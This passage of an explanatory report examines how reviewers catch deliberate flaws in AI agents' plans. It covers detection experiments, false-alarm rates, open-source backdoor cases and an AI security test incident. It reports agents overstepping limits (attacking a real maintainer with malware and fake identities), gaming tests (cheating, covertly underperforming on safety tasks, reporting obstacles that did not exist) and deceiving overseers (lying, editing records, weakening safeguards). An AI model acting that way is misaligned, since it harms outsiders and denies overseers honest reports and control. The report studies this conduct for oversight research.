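Inserted flaws can also be too easy to spot for reasons largely unrelated to the flaw. In the early rounds of the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a very small model could tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones almost perfectly by their style. A verifier trained on those solutions might learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. In later rounds, the small model could hardly tell the two kinds of solution apart. McAleese and colleagues found that small models struggled to tell which programs contained their inserted bugs, so the bugs probably left no obvious traces.

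Even without such traces, people may insert a narrower range of flaws than a model makes by accident. One version of the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained mostly on inserted bugs, tended not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert more natural flaws, and Kirchner and colleagues proposed using their sneaky prover for this. That might widen the range of flaws, but neither team studied bugs spread over many lines of a large program. A critic that does well on a short program with one bug might still miss a flaw spread thinly across a plan.

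The reviewers in these experiments also knew they were looking for mistakes. Wen and colleagues paid them twice as much for a correct judgement of a reading question as for a wrong one. Someone who has approved months of sound hospital plans has less reason to be suspicious and would probably notice fewer flaws. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues stopped checking every step after a single practice task. A warning may also matter more for deliberate flaws than for accidental ones, because a reviewer who expects only honest mistakes has no reason to ask who would benefit from an account that never closes.

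On the other hand, some of these experiments understate how well reviewers would do at the hospital. Forty-five seconds is very little time to check a solution, and a specialist in medical records would know more about the hospital's plan than the contractors knew about some of the code. McAleese and colleagues thought that the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge, both of which the hospital can do something about.

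### False alarms when flaws are rare

A reviewer who objected to every plan would never miss a flaw, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, AI critics that reported more nonexistent problems also caught more real ones. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it.

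Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that auditors who had AI help and could look anywhere in full research records separated sabotaged from honest work little better than chance. Their AUROC, which reflects both missed sabotage and false alarms, was 0.59, not significantly above the chance level of 0.5.

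Even a much better reviewer would raise many false alarms if flaws were rare. In an invented example, the hospital's reviewer examines 1,000 plans, 10 of which contain a placed flaw. The reviewer objects to 80 percent of the flawed plans and wrongly objects to 5 percent of the sound ones. The result is 8 correct objections and about 50 false alarms, so only about one objection in seven is right. In an experiment where half of the 1,000 plans were flawed, the same reviewer would make 400 correct objections and 25 wrong ones, so 94 percent of the objections would be right.

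A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per plan is also hard to achieve. A reviewer who opens 20 steps, as in the step-by-step tests of staff hours, can wrongly object to only 0.26 percent of sound steps. A reviewer who wrongly objected to 1 percent of them would raise a false alarm on 18 percent of sound plans, and only about 4 percent of the objections would be right.

The hospital could send every plan that draws an objection to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer had the original error rates of 20 and 5 percent and made mistakes independently of the first, about 72 percent of the plans that both objected to would be flawed. But on average 3.6 of the 10 flawed plans would go ahead instead of 2. The second reviewer's mistakes also probably wouldn't be independent, because a sound step that looks odd to one person may look odd to another.

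The harm from a false alarm depends on what the hospital does after an objection. Adding an end date to an account takes a minute and does little harm if the planner had already closed the account in another step, so the reviewer can act on a weak suspicion. Retiring the agent because it seems hostile is much more disruptive, and a single objection with a one in seven chance of being right isn't enough to justify it.

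## Cases from open-source software and AI agents

People who review open-source software, unlike participants in most experiments, seldom have any warning that a flaw is present. Anyone can read an open-source program's code and propose changes to it, and the program's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Maintainers routinely choose which files to inspect, and occasionally someone tries to get a deliberate flaw past them.

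### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a package of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In early 2024, a developer noticed that logins to his Linux system were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer, in the official releases of XZ Utils, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He had not been reviewing the project's code, and he wrote that he was not a security researcher.

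According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and someone who looked through the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. Another part was only in the packaged releases. Reviewers had little reason to open the test files or the packages, because test data isn't supposed to affect the finished program and people who have read the repository expect the package to match it.

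Random inspection would probably have done no better. A reviewer who drew one of the test files would have seen compressed data that no person can read, and would almost certainly have missed the flaw. But comparing the package with the repository would have revealed a difference.

The first affected release came out in late February, and Freund published his discovery on 29 March. Few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those only in pre-release form. The slow logins served as an unplanned outcome check. This is only mildly encouraging, because a faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

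Freund also had to judge whether the flaw was deliberate and who was responsible for it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with one distribution's copy. He then considered whether an intruder had taken over the computer of the developer who had submitted the files. He thought this less likely because that developer had discussed supposed fixes on public mailing lists over several weeks. A reviewer who sees only a single plan doesn't have this kind of evidence about a person's conduct over time.

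### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that they did this for a paper on "hypocrite commits", which came out in February 2021.

The maintainers could read every line of each patch, but reviewers with many patches have reason to skim those that look routine. DesdeLinux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that the researchers prepared five patches, four of them containing vulnerabilities, and that the maintainers rejected all four. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the study's faulty code reached the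 main version of the kernel.

Review therefore stopped these flaws before they could do harm, but four rejections are weak evidence about how often review would stop such flaws. Maintainers who missed half of all such patches would still reject four in a row about 6 percent of the time. A maintainer can also reject a patch without noticing its flaw, for example because the change seems unnecessary.

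The dispute began only in April 2021, when patches from a separate Minnesota project angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised an audit. Developers re-reviewed 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

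The audit had to separate deliberate flaws from honest mistakes, since the university's contributors had made both, as LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* notes. The board had already said that the patches that set off the dispute appeared to be in good faith. Checking everything from a contributor who has deceived people takes a lot of work. Here, four flawed patches led to more than 400 reviews.

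Even so, the audit missed an email address. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers confirmed the board's findings but added that a visiting student had sent four patches from an address missing from the board's list. Nothing suggests that these patches were malicious. An audit of all of a contributor's work can cover only the work that the auditors know came from that contributor.

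The researchers had experimented on maintainers who had not agreed to take part. LWN reported that the Linux Foundation asked them to disclose all the flawed patches and withdraw the paper, and they withdrew it. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". A hospital that wants to test its reviewers with flawed plans could avoid experimenting on people without their knowledge by telling them that such plans will sometimes appear, without saying which ones.

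### The maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a more recent attempt in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. In the test, AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

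The agent in the most serious case was Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. It apparently mistook a public software project for part of the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then invented several identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer could inspect the whole change. The agent presented it as a fix for a crash and, from a second account, claimed to have reviewed it and found nothing wrong. A busy maintainer might have skipped a careful check as a result. But a member of the public had become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of about a day and a half, in which this person publicly warned that the change contained malware and the agent denied it. The agent also edited its earlier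 activity to look harmless. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent stopped only when its allotted time ran out.

Human review caught the problem before anyone merged the code. This is probably partly because maintainers lose almost nothing by refusing a stranger's change, whereas a hospital that rejects its agent's plan still has to move its records. The maintainer also didn't have to rely on one person's reading of the code, because someone else had tested it. AISI nevertheless warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", since human vigilance was the only safeguard.

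AISI could have read everything the agent did, but nobody was watching this evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI learned of the attempt through an alert on 28 July, when the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then looked through the agents' records, found the malicious change and ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

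Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These numbers can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had removed safeguards and in some runs had misconfigured the task so that it seemed to have no permitted solution.

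### Honest errors, shortcuts and concealment

Current agents certainly make honest mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, an agent logged the wrong date. There is also some case for calling the attack on the maintainer an honest mistake. Exercises of this kind often contain simulated people, the agent repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

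Later experiments make this reading much less plausible. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers resumed the agent's task in a simulation from just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited its notes to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

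An agent that was merely confused should sometimes err toward caution. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

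In July 2026, Anthropic explained a similar set of incidents by saying that its models had attacked real computers during tests because they believed the computers were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when its researchers showed them the results of single actions without the earlier context.

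These findings also show a limit to what a reviewer can learn by questioning a planner, because Mythos 5 could correctly call an action harmful and then take it. If the hospital's agent says that an account with no end date would be dangerous, the reviewer still has to check whether the plan creates one.

The evidence is better for reward-seeking shortcuts, in which an agent meets the measure of success without doing the task as intended. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

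METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, though METR considers neither figure robust. Someone who checked only whether the final answers were right would greatly overestimate the model's ability. In the hospital's rehearsal, an agent that had to make the record counts match might change the count instead of recovering the lost records, so it should have no access to the program that counts them.

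The attack on the maintainer also fits this reading, because everything the agent did served the assigned task. Infobae reports an experiment in which Anthropic warned Mythos 5 that it might harm real people. When the warning came before the attack started, the share of replays in which the model attacked fell from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 percent. AISI's edits probably had so little effect because the replays began after the agent had chosen its strategy. If hospital agents behave similarly, an objection raised before the plan starts will be far more effective than one raised halfway through the weekend.

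It is less clear whether training selected for these shortcuts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours completing tasks is responsible, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

Deliberate concealment has also occurred. The agent that attacked the project lied about its code after someone identified it as malware, and planned to delay its second account's endorsement so that the endorsement would look independent. METR mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In October, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) described two OpenAI agents that weakened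 a safeguard during ordinary coding work. One of them denied it when its user asked. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic, however, found no attempt to hide evidence in the incidents it assessed in September, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Its October assessment, according to Infobae, called the false identities a severe form of dishonesty but again found that the model was pursuing only its task. On this evidence, current agents mostly conceal things to finish a job or to avoid blame for how they did it. A shortcut hidden for these reasons can still be as hard for a reviewer to find as a flaw placed by a hostile planner.

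One recent finding fits none of the three readings well. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed their newest model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model met about 10 percent of the hidden requirements on the tasks described as safety research and 16 percent on those described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

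A member of the team said there was no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, a reviewer of one session would see only mediocre work. Researchers found the difference by comparing totals across many tasks, which is also how errors spread thinly over a plan would show up.

### Flaws missing from the record

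This section includes only cases that somebody detected. If ten cases are known, reviewers may have found all the deliberate flaws or only 1 percent of a thousand. As with natural bugs, the known flaws were probably easier to find than the rest, so these cases show how detection can happen but not how often it does.

Developers can search old records for cases they missed. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

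Two searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds 20 flaws and a second finds 15, including 5 of the first 20. The second search found a quarter of the flaws that the first one found. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 60 in total, and both searches missed 30 of them.

This works only if the searches are independent, and two searches by similar AI models probably aren't. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A second monitor with the same weakness would miss the same cases, and the calculated number of cases left to find would then be close to zero.

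A fall in the number of known cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. In AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.
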